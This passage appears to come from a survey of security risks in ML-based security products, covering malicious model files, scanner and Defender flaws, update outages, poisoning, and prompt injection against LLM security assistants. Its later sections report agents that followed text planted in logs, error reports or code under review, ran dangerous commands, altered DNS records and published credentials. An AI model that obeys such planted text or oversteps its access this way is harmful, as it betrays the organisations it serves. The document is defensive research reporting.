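*Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a model named goober2, which a user called baller23 uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. When someone loaded the model, it tried to open a connection through which a remote computer could control the machine. Because goober2 and many other flagged models appeared to come from a South Korean research network, the paper suggests that security researchers may have made them.

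One defence is to scan a file before loading it. The scanner PickleScan relies on a list of forbidden functions, so a dangerous function missing from the list gets through. JFrog reported three previously unknown flaws in PickleScan, and ThreatCluster, a service that collects threat reports, lists two critical ones from 2026. PyTorch also has an option meant to load only a file's weights. A 2025 flaw bypassed this option in older versions of PyTorch, and Promptfoo, which makes a competing scanner, rates that flaw as critical.

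A safer file format removes most of the problem. Hugging Face's safetensors format holds arrays of numbers and a short text header that describes them, with no instructions to run. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, spent two person-weeks reviewing the library that reads it. They found no high-severity flaws, but found that anyone could append data to a safetensors file without making it invalid. An attacker could use this to build one file that two programs read as different models. An auditor who opens a vendor's model with a standard tool might then test a different model from the one the product runs, so using the product's own loader is safer.

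EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* gives the view of one of the organisations behind the review. The auditors were more cautious and recommended adding a signature and a version number to the format before wider adoption, and replacing the header's text format in the long run.

Old models also have to be converted to the new format. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the tool for converting PyTorch models could run malicious code, because it had to load the pickle file first. The security company HiddenLayer has examined the same weakness in Hugging Face's conversion service. Vendors should therefore convert old models on an isolated machine. Even a safe format does not help if the library that loads the file runs code from its metadata, a flaw that ThreatCluster reports in several popular ML libraries.

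How much this matters for a security product depends on where it loads its models. CrowdStrike compiles its on-sensor models into each release of the sensor, so attackers probably have little opportunity to use this attack on customers' machines. The vendor's training servers are more exposed, especially if its data scientists download models to experiment with.

### Code that opens hostile files

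Before a model can classify a file, a program has to open it and extract its features. Attackers write many of those files, and endpoint products usually open them with more rights than the user has, because they need to read, lock and delete anything on the machine. A mistake in that program can give those rights to an attacker.

In 2026, a researcher using the names Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse published exploits for a series of such flaws in Microsoft Defender, the first three in April. *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers those three. *Microsoft Patches RoguePlanet Defender Flaw That Can Grant SYSTEM Privileges* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers the fourth, and *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (Arghire, 2026) covers the fifth. The fourth can grant the privileges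 of SYSTEM, the account under which Windows runs its own services, which has almost unlimited rights on the machine.

| Exploit | What it gives an attacker | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | Higher rights on the machine | Attackers used it; Microsoft patched it |
| RedSun | SYSTEM rights | Attackers used it; Microsoft patched it by late May |
| UnDefend | A way to stop Defender working properly | Attackers used it; Microsoft patched it by late May |
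| RoguePlanet | SYSTEM rights | Microsoft patched it nearly a month after publication |
| ShieldCrash | SYSTEM rights | It worked on machines with the September 2026 updates |

The four flaws that raise an attacker's rights are most useful to someone who can already run a program on the machine, because they give that person full control of it. Incident responders at the security company Huntress saw one attacker use the first three exploits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies until 3 June to install the patches for RedSun and UnDefend or stop using the product.

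None of the published causes involves a model. In RedSun, the scanning engine followed links to files without checking them properly. RoguePlanet exploited a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of events, and worked even with real-time protection switched off. The researcher also reported that Microsoft's hardening changes in the RoguePlanet update could make Defender leak eight bytes of memory to drivers.

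ML code adds more places for such mistakes. The libraries can open images, sound, compressed files and other complicated formats, and Anley points out that these features remain a risk even if the product never uses them. Gupta and Galinkin (2020), in *Green Lighting ML*, observed that very few model interfaces check anything about an input beyond its dimensions. Evtimov and colleagues also found that input checks in the deployed systems they examined at Microsoft were less robust than the models they protected. If one model let an invalid input through, later models and code processed data they weren't built for, and a deliberately hostile input could compromise the whole system this way.

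### Outside models, libraries and servers

A vendor that builds on PyTorch also depends on the people who supply PyTorch's components. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records an attack through one such component, the torchtriton package in PyTorch's daily test version. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and the installer gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's own store. The malicious package collected the machine's list of user accounts, the folder where login keys are usually kept and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out disguised as DNS lookups. An affected security vendor could have lost the keys to its source code or its training data.

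Chen and Pattabiraman showed that outside training code can also be designed to leak training data. Anley adds that some systems that spread training over several computers accept jobs from anyone who can reach them. TensorFlow's documentation warns users about this. The designers expect a firewall to protect the servers, but NCC Group often finds training and live systems on the same cloud network. It also regularly finds unprotected notebook servers, on which data scientists write and run code in a browser. An attacker who gets into one can change the model directly, without having to find inputs that it gets wrong. The security company Trend Micro found 1,453 AI models in exposed container registries, which store packaged software ready to run.

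Few published audits show how common such flaws are. The consultancy Trail of Bits has released several. Its *AI/ML Security and Safety* lists only two public engagements in this field, safetensors and YOLOv7 (a program that finds objects in images). The firm also published a review of Gradio, which developers use to build web pages for models. The figures below come from the safetensors report and the firm's *YOLOv7* (2023) and *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024).

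| Software | Findings | Most serious problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors (March 2023) | 10: none high, 3 medium, 3 low, 3 informational, 1 undetermined | Appended data; calculations that can overflow; too few tests with hostile input | Its backers moved to make it the default format |
| YOLOv7 (October 2023) | 12: 5 high, 2 medium, 4 low, 1 informational | Model and settings files that run code; unsafe system commands | The maintainers did not reply; still unfixed in November 2023 |
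| Gradio 5 (October 2024) | 8 high, plus less severe ones | Theft of files and accounts; full control of a central server | The developers fixed the reported flaws before release |

None of the three is a security product, and the counts can't be used to rank them because the reviews differed in length and scope. Trail of Bits also warns that time limits make any list of findings incomplete. The YOLOv7 reviewers stressed that the model was an academic prototype, although companies had put it into commercial products.

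Developers often convert a finished model into a faster form before they ship it, and the converted model can behave differently from the original. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) explains that YOLOv7's conversion recorded the steps the model took on one example, so it missed any step that depended on the input. The reviewers generated an input for which the original and converted models gave different outputs. An attacker could use this flaw to publish a model that behaves well until someone converts it. A vendor that ships the converted model therefore needs to test that version as well as the original.

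### Updates that reach every machine at once

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor crashed Windows computers around the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* put the number at 8.5 million, with airlines, banks and hospitals among those affected.

The failure came from an update containing behavioural rules written by the company's engineers, not from a machine-learning model. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls these rules "separate and distinct" from the AI on the sensor. The case is relevant to models because it shows how much damage a small error can do when an update system delivers it to a privileged program.

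In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule for monitoring how Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nothing went wrong until 19 July, when one of two new rules tested the 21st field. The sensor looked for the missing value and read past the end of a list in memory. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

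Several checks had failed to reveal the mismatch.

| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Tests of the sensor release | All the test rules accepted any value in field 21, so the sensor never had to read it |
| Stress test in March | The test rule also accepted any value |
| Use by customers from March | The first four rules ignored field 21 too |
| Automatic validator | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
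| Limited first release | CrowdStrike did not stage the release of these rules |

The validator compared each new rule with the definition that contained the error, so it could not have found the mismatch. An auditor reviewing a vendor's checks should ask where the correct answer used in each check comes from.

CrowdStrike released its ML models more safely than its rules. *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that on-sensor models arrive only with a new release of the sensor, which goes to the company's own machines first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two releases behind, but they had no such choice over the rules. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases and customer controls for the rules, and a check that stops the sensor reading past the end of the list. Its *Tech Analysis* concludes that attackers could not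 have used the bug to run code or gain higher privileges.

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, had a failure closer to a model on 18 November 2025. It scores each web request with a model that estimates whether a program or a person sent it. The model relies on a file that lists its features, and Cloudflare sends a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The software that reads the file had room for 200 features and crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling the usual 60 or so features would give only about 120, so the increase must have been larger.

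Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. An older version of the software didn't crash, but it gave every request a score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots turned away many genuine visitors. The fault was in the data and code that feed the model, not in its weights. That data and code are part of the ML component, but a test of the model's accuracy would not have found the fault. An auditor can ask what verdict a product gives when its model receives a damaged file or no file.

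Vendors send updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. But both faults caused crashes almost as soon as a machine used the new data, so testing the data on a small group of machines for a few minutes would probably have caught them. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users.

The code and data around a model can also make it hard to replace. In the Microsoft systems, Evtimov and colleagues found code that expected a model's outputs to follow a particular pattern, and stored data that only the old model could match. Engineers had to run the old and new models side by side until enough new data had built up, so models with known weaknesses stayed in use for a long time. The researchers recommend putting separate checks in front of the model, because a vendor can update these without retraining the model.

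### Poisoning through shared samples and borrowed labels

An attacker can also target a model through the samples the vendor trains it on. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* notes that poisoned data can arrive through the supply chain, so the attacker may not need access to the vendor's own systems.

The best-known case in security concerns VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus engines and shares the results. According to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), McAfee's research team investigated an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had uploaded many samples in a short time. The samples all had the same compile time and their code was 74% to 98% similar, so the researchers concluded that a tool for rewriting program code had produced them from a single original. Some could not even run, but the engines still classified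 them as the same ransomware.

The database lists this as poisoning but gives no information about who did it or whether any vendor's model got worse. The mechanism is still plausible. A model that trains on thousands of near-copies gives one family too much weight, and if some of them are broken files, it also learns to classify harmless broken files as ransomware. Copied labels can make this worse. If one engine flags a file and two others copy its verdict, a vendor that accepts the label because three engines agree is relying on one engine's judgment.

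An experiment by NCC Group shows why ordinary testing can miss poisoned data. Its staff trained a simple face-recognition system to admit only Anley, then added pictures of other people in flat tweed caps to the images of him and retrained it. It still admitted Anley and refused other people, except that it let in almost anyone wearing a flat cap. It would have scored well on a test set without caps. Anyone looking through the training images would have quickly seen the problem, much as McAfee's researchers found theirs by examining the samples.

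### What an ordinary software audit would catch

A reviewer can find most of the faults in this section without knowing machine learning. All eight high-severity findings in Gradio were ordinary web and server faults. Any code reviewer would also recognise eight of the 12 YOLOv7 findings, such as unsafe system commands and missing tests. The other four concerned model files that run code and the conversion of the model. Code reviewers also know to look for faults like the missing memory check in CrowdStrike's sensor and the careless handling of links in Defender.

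A competent audit can still miss faults it ought to find. CrowdStrike ran each new sensor release through Microsoft's certification tests, but only with the rules available at the time, and the rule that caused the crash came months later. A contract that covers only the product's code may leave out rules, feature files and models because the vendor regards them as data. Automated tools also have limits. On YOLOv7, a standard set of searches found only code-quality problems, and Trail of Bits' own rules for ML libraries found one security flaw.

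An ordinary code audit won't catch poisoned samples, because the code that reads them may work correctly. It also won't catch faults that appear only when several models work together. Evtimov and colleagues also observed that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, and recommend that a product stop answering after several bad inputs. Auditors routinely ask for such a limit on failed logins, but may not think to ask for one on a classifier.

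Trail of Bits argues that reviews by a single kind of specialist miss faults that fall between disciplines. The firm sells the work of mixed teams, so it has an interest in making this argument, but Gupta and Galinkin describe a similar gap inside companies. The engineers who deploy a model concentrate on keeping the service running and may never hear of the weaknesses its builders know about. An auditor can ask both groups which inputs the model should never receive and what stops those inputs from reaching it.

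## Security assistants built on language models

Almost any text is valid input to an assistant built on a language model, so its builders have a harder time specifying which inputs it should never receive than the builders of a malware classifier, which takes a fixed list of numbers.

Most of these assistants are used in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alerts. Some only summarise alerts. Others triage them, separating those to close from those a person should see, or search logs to investigate an incident. Some review source code for vulnerabilities, and a few can also take action, such as blocking an address or disabling an account. Buyers want them because most alerts are false alarms and analysts have little time for each one.

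An attacker who fools a classifier can at most cause a wrong score. An assistant is also exposed to prompt injection, because its model receives the operator's instructions and the evidence as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If the assistant has tools, such as a command line, the attacker may be able to make it take actions as well as give a wrong verdict.

### How a log line reaches the assistant

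Anyone who sends a request to a company's public website controls several parts of it, including the user agent, a label that normally names the browser but can hold a sentence instead. The web server writes the request to its log. A firewall that blocks the request may also log it word for word, so blocking it doesn't always keep the text out of the logs.

The log goes to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects records from across the organisation, sorts them into fields and raises an alert when they match a rule. The SIEM still records which field the text came from, but that information can easily be lost when the assistant's software pastes the alert into a prompt with the operator's instructions and the analyst's question. A stranger who has no account and never sees the prompt can therefore get text into it through the log. The model's answer then goes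 to the analyst's screen, a ticket or another program.

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, call the hand-over from SIEM to model the most critical boundary in this pipeline. They also describe a second way for attackers to get text into the pipeline. A SIEM often looks up suspicious addresses in shared threat feeds, and anyone who can contribute to a public feed can write an entry's description. An attacker can plant text there, and it can remain until an alert makes the SIEM fetch it.

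Many assistants first search a store of logs and give the model only the entries that best match the analyst's question. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested how this step affects attacks that plant text in a log. The planted text was meant to make a summary give the attacker's email address as the contact for the incident. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 trials on five small open models. With only ten log entries, one of them planted, the rate was 60.4%. With 100 entries and one planted, the search never retrieved the planted entry, so the attack always failed. A test with no successful attacks therefore means little unless it also records whether the planted text reached the model. A large log offers little protection, since an analyst who narrows a search to a few suspicious entries recreates the ten-entry case.

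### Manipulated verdicts and summaries

An attacker can do harm even when the assistant has no tools. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested gpt-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, on three tasks: labelling log entries as malicious or benign, summarising them, and recommending a response. They wrote synthetic logs modelled on two public datasets. For each of 48 conditions, they used 120 malicious entries and planted text in one field of each entry that an attacker could control.

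Two of the four kinds of planted text had little effect. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label, and text made to look encoded never worked on any task. A false claim of authority worked much better, as did text that imitated the log's structure so that a verdict seemed to follow it. The table gives the share of malicious entries for which the two more effective kinds succeeded. The last two defences also include the field marking in the second column.

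| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Suspicious words removed | Answer limited to fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
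| Response, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the easiest to manipulate because they can mislead by leaving something out. In the 96% condition, nearly all of them omitted the attack or played it down without calling the entry benign, so a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed them.

Pandey and Bhujang report that the average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the strongest one. That average includes the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. For the two kinds in the table, the rate fell from about half to just under a quarter. Restricting the answer to fixed options prevents unexpected output, but the model can still pick the wrong option.

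The study didn't test the model without planted text, so it doesn't directly measure how often the model misses attacks unaided. The encoded-looking text is a rough substitute, and since it never succeeded, the model probably made few such mistakes. The results also don't show how often each defence made the model flag benign entries. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but the real figure was zero, so an auditor should test the model that the product uses.

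Real pipelines cut, rewrite and drop parts of logs, and synthetic entries don't reproduce this. *Poisoning the SOC*, which Seymour of Salesforce presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, used a real company's pipeline. Seymour first listed the attacker-controlled fields that survive entry into a SIEM in production use, then planted text in each field to see whether it reached the agents (assistants that can take several steps and use tools by themselves) and changed what they did. The published abstract names suppressed detections, decoy investigations and attacker-directed tool calls as possible results. The design is more realistic than Pandey and Bhujang's, but the abstract gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

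At the same conference, a Microsoft researcher reported trials that each changed one piece of the evidence given to a triage agent. According to Wilson, in *The Weight of Evidence*, one attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the agent's explanation stayed coherent. Wilson advises teams to prioritize monitoring wrongly closed alerts over unnecessary escalations. A person sees an alert that is escalated by mistake, but nobody may ever look at a closed alert again.

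### Assistants that can run commands

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models as assistants that fix problems in cloud systems. Such assistants are not security products, but they read the same sort of logs. Shah wrote 32 log texts with planted commands and 10 harmless log texts, and ran each five times per model. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. In one version, the operator's instructions allowed the assistant to fix problems, and in another they told it only to report them.

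| Model | Ran the planted command, allowed to fix | Ran the planted command, told only to report | Ran any dangerous command, allowed to fix | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs, allowed to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
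| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (last column) as on logs with planted text, so most of its 15.6% may be over-eager repair work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it, although it never ran the exact planted command. Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72% of trials, and in one case Gemini removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest.

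Sonnet's 0% does not mean that it resists such attacks in general. The security start-up Tenet showed a similar attack at DEF CON 34 and reported that it worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the same Sonnet 4.6. According to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet sent a request that web-protection company Cloudflare's firewall blocked and logged. When someone asked the agent to review blocked requests, it followed the text in the log and changed the records that direct web and email traffic.

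Shah used a fixed set of texts, while Tenet could look for wording that worked, which may explain much of the gap. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet had one AI agent use another's refusals to find such wording, according to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to come from the share that use Cloudflare (42%) or the monitoring service Datadog (48%). Tenet found 48 companies with a potentially exposed Cloudflare set-up, six of them in the Fortune 500. Tenet sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from high estimates of exposure.

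Code review exposes an assistant in the same way, because the code under review may come from an attacker. In AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf report an experiment with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They added a harmful program to an open-source library, with documentation that presented it as a routine security check. When they asked the agents to test the library's security, the agents ran the program. The researchers had written the files for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same files also worked on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, the newer models noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway.

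The attack needs a mode, optional in both products, in which a classifier approves commands it labels safe instead of leaving approval to the user. The AI Now Institute says that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but doesn't report how often it failed, so the success rate can't be calculated. It told both companies, although the finding fell outside the scope of their disclosure programmes. The Hacker News (2026) notes that users can't wait for a patch because the weakness is in the design.

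### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, and The Hacker News knew of no criminal use of the AI Now Institute's method. Some other cases come from outside the laboratory. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample containing text that told AI analysts to report no malware. The text failed on both models the company tried. The AI Now Institute also cites the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for programmers, who hid an instruction in the tool telling AI agents to delete code. Claude Code stopped at that instruction, but some other agents did not. Shah cites an attack in which someone put destructive instructions for Amazon's coding assistant into the assistant's own extension.

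In June 2026 Tenet tested an attack on agents in ordinary use, using a harmless package. Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software, gives each customer an identifier that lets programs submit reports, and many customers leave it in public view. Tenet planted fake reports that suggested running the package. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran it and that 2,388 organisations had exposed identifiers. Sentry declined to fix the root cause, according to Callahan's *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*.

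### Where case data goes

An assistant can also expose information that nobody meant to share. Logs often contain passwords, internal addresses and customer records, and each stage of the pipeline may make another copy, including in the search store and the assistant's log of prompts and answers. If an outside company runs the model, that company receives everything in the prompt. If it also trains on the prompts, the case data is exposed to the membership-inference attacks described earlier. An answer may also put a password into a ticket that many people can read.

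Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues could make the tool run commands by writing them into the title of a proposed change. The tool collected credentials from its own environment and published them as a security finding. Similar attacks worked on agents from Google and GitHub, and the Google agent revealed an access key.

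Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the findings, but none removed the underlying cause. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid $100 and banned the tool from using one command. Guan says the attack still works in principle because the agent has more access than a code review needs. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions but did not reduce its access. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of the design.

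Google made a narrower repair to Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises logs for its cloud customers. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), by the security company Tenable, explains that an outsider could plant text in a log through a user agent, and the summary might then show the customer a convincing link to a fraudulent site. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024 and rated it medium severity. By March 2025 Google had stopped the summaries from displaying clickable links, which prevents one kind of harm, although the model still reads the planted text.

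An organisation can also send the model less data. The log-search tool in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) gives the model a few sample lines, from which it infers the format and writes a short program. The program then reads the full log with outgoing network connections blocked. The results still need the same protection as the log. For the assistant's own records, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests storing identifiers, labels and pointers instead of full text. The paper gives cost as the reason, but storing less text also leaves fewer copies to protect.

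Running the model in-house keeps prompts away from outside companies, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection. The Emerging Evaluations Project ran all five models in its test locally, and two of them followed the planted text in at least 90% of trials with ten log entries and one planted.

### Separating evidence from instructions

Telling the model to distrust log fields helped Pandey and Bhujang's classifier a lot, but it helped much less with summaries. A stronger measure is to remove or isolate text written by outsiders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the fields that the cloud provider fills in from those that clients supply, and limiting the length of the client fields before the model reads them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which cleaning telemetry based on its structure blocked attacks on agents that manage IT systems, without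 hurting normal performance. The attacks came from Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*.

That result may not carry over to security work. An agent can often find the cause of an outage without the text that users typed, but a security analyst's main evidence may be the attacker's text.

Shah ran the 32 attack texts through commercial filters that look for planted instructions. Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none, but both caught these texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect the data that an agent retrieves with its tools. Google replied that it does not accept reports of such bypasses, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

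In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) found that a filter based on Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software caught 94.5% of 200 planted texts, while the unprotected model recognised 25%. The filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines, which is too few errors to estimate the rate precisely.

The choice of test texts probably explains much of the difference. Koutidis and colleagues used public collections of prompts written to get harmful content out of a chatbot, and hid them in log lines, where such requests look out of place. Many of Shah's texts looked like a company's own repair instructions, which an attacker would be more likely to imitate. An auditor should therefore ask which texts a vendor's filter was tested on before giving much weight to its detection rate.

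The filter also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Screening the calls first with a smaller model cut this to 0.18 seconds, but the combination caught only 58% of the planted texts. Gazani and colleagues add a pattern check that takes little compute in the SIEM before the language-model filter. They also report blocked attempts to the analysts, who would otherwise not see that someone was attacking their assistant.

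### Limiting what the assistant can do

Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. An assistant that can only read logs cannot change a system, whatever the logs contain, but it can still write a misleading summary, as Pandey and Bhujang's tests show. Shah's results also suggest that removing an assistant's ability to act is safer than telling it not to act, since Llama ran 30% of the planted commands after being told only to report.

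Tenet recommends blocking outgoing network access by default, which would stop an agent from downloading an attacker's program or sending data out. It would not necessarily have stopped the Cloudflare attack, in which the agent did the damage through a connection it was allowed to use. Isolating the agent from the rest of the machine also helps, but the AI Now Institute points to flaws found in Claude Code's isolation system in 2026.

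The AI Now Institute goes further and advises against letting any AI agent read untrusted data if the agent can run code or reach sensitive systems, or if its output informs security decisions. Taken literally, that last condition rules out most of the assistants in this section, including those that only write summaries.

Koutidis and colleagues prefer to put checks outside the model. Their assistant chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or stopping a process, and supplies the address or process number. Ordinary software then checks that value and builds the command from a template, rather than letting the assistant write it. An attacker can no longer influence the form of the command, but may still influence which action the assistant chooses and what it targets. The check would accept a genuine customer's address as easily as an attacker's.

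The researchers tested the assistant on three staged attacks with 54 alerts, and it proposed 41 actions. All 36 actions it proposed in response to a password-guessing attack were correct. In the second attack it chose the wrong target for its one action, and in the third it proposed four times to block an address when it should have disabled a stolen account. The researchers conclude that their controls contained both errors. However, they had set the system to hold every action for human approval, so the automatic checks never had to stop a command in the live test.

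The protection in that test therefore came from human approval, which both Shah and Tenet recommend for risky commands. The AI Now Institute doubts that it works reliably in practice, citing research on people's tendency to trust automated advice and on fatigue from frequent requests. A busy analyst might well approve blocking an attacker's address, which looks sensible, without noticing that the stolen account still works. None of these tests measured how often a reviewer would catch such a mistake.

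## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

Human approval helps only if the people who give it check what they approve. Researchers have asked security staff how they check, what they want from the tools they buy and who is responsible for mistakes. Interviews are good evidence on these questions, but they can't establish how often a model fails, because analysts may never learn of the attacks they missed. People may also overstate how carefully they check.

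### What makes a team keep or drop a tool

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 people who built, managed, studied or used tools that classify attacks. The interviews ran from November 2021 to September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Seven participants were managers and only two were security analysts. The researchers recruited nobody in the European Economic Area or mainland China because their ethics board could not readily support the privacy requirements there. The US National Science Foundation, Amazon, C3.AI and a joint institute of IBM and the University of Illinois funded the work, and one of the researchers worked for a security vendor, Blue Hexagon.

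The people interviewed cared at least as much about accuracy, above all false alarms, as about explanations, although academics had mostly blamed the slow adoption of ML tools on a lack of explanations. Ten named accuracy as a factor in choosing a tool, and ten named usability, which includes how easy the output is to understand. These counts don't prove that false alarms matter more than explanations, but participants gave stronger evidence when they described false alarms as a reason to get rid of a tool. One manager said that annoyed customers throw it out immediately. Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, partly because another tool might catch them.

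Vendors have a commercial reason to set a high detection threshold. One participant admitted that keeping the false-positive rate very low sometimes means losing many true detections. A buyer who asks only about false alarms may end up with a product that misses more threats, so it helps to ask for both the false-positive rate and the detection rate at the threshold the product uses.

Ten participants used ML and hand-written rules together, and several thought that ML should never work alone. They did not always find rules easier to understand. The reason for an alarm is clear when the rule is simple, but real rule sets are complicated and the person reading the alarm often didn't write the rule. One manager said that analysts then look for the author to ask what the rule means. The same manager guessed that even good signatures last 30 to 90 days and models 90 days to six months. An auditor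 who assumes the rules are readable and examines only the model may therefore miss problems such as the exceptions hidden in Cortex XDR's rules.

### Correct alarms that nobody wants

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in the UK. The Oxford team recruited through senior managers, so the sample was not random.

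The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst's remark about the alarms that analysts have to examine. The team found that most of these alarms were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity has a legitimate reason. One customer sold an item called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting data from a database, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The distinction between benign triggers and false positives may explain why an earlier study found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

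A vendor can count a benign trigger as a correct detection while the customer's analysts count it as a false alarm, so the same product can have two very different false-positive rates. An auditor needs to know who labelled the alarms and whether they knew the customer's network.

Only two of the 20 people surveyed used ML tools. The interviewees' reasons for not using them included false alarms, doubts about ML in commercial products and a lack of past data for training. One analyst pointed out that no organization accredits model designs, which can keep such tools off government networks. Only one or two people gave each reason, so the study can't show which mattered most.

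### What analysts want explained

In a 2020 usability test supported by the US Navy, six Navy analysts tried two ML tools on an isolated test network. They had no clear idea how the tools calculated their scores, and as a result they mistrusted or misused the tools. The researchers found no link between performance and education or years of experience, but with six people they could have detected only a very strong one.

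Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues showed their participants four kinds of explanation: the features that most affected the verdict, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address. At least 14 of the 18 thought each kind would help, but this is weak evidence because it is easy to approve of an idea in an interview. Their reservations are more informative. Ten wanted explanations to check the model, and nine wanted to understand the attack itself, including who was behind it, whether it had happened before and which addresses to block. Nobody thought a confidence score helped with understanding the attack. One participant said that a verdict with 72% confidence makes security people nervous, while a manager liked the idea of manually investigating anything below 70%.

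Some participants worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Participants also wanted the option to withhold parts of an explanation. One manager, whose company had its own customers, feared that explanations would give away intellectual property and wanted to show more to the most trusted customers. Buyers also have reason to ask about redaction, because explanations can expose their private inputs.

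### Language models and the fear of missed attacks

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent interviews in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Between January 2025 and April 2026 they spoke to 25 people (19 in the EU and six in the US) from 17 organisations. All worked in security operations centres and had used language models. Participants sketched an ideal workflow on a shared whiteboard, argued against their own design and then rated five risks. German public bodies and the company nicos AG funded the work.

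Participants valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat news, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. In almost all the interviews, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating. A chief information security officer (CISO) described how their worries had changed: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

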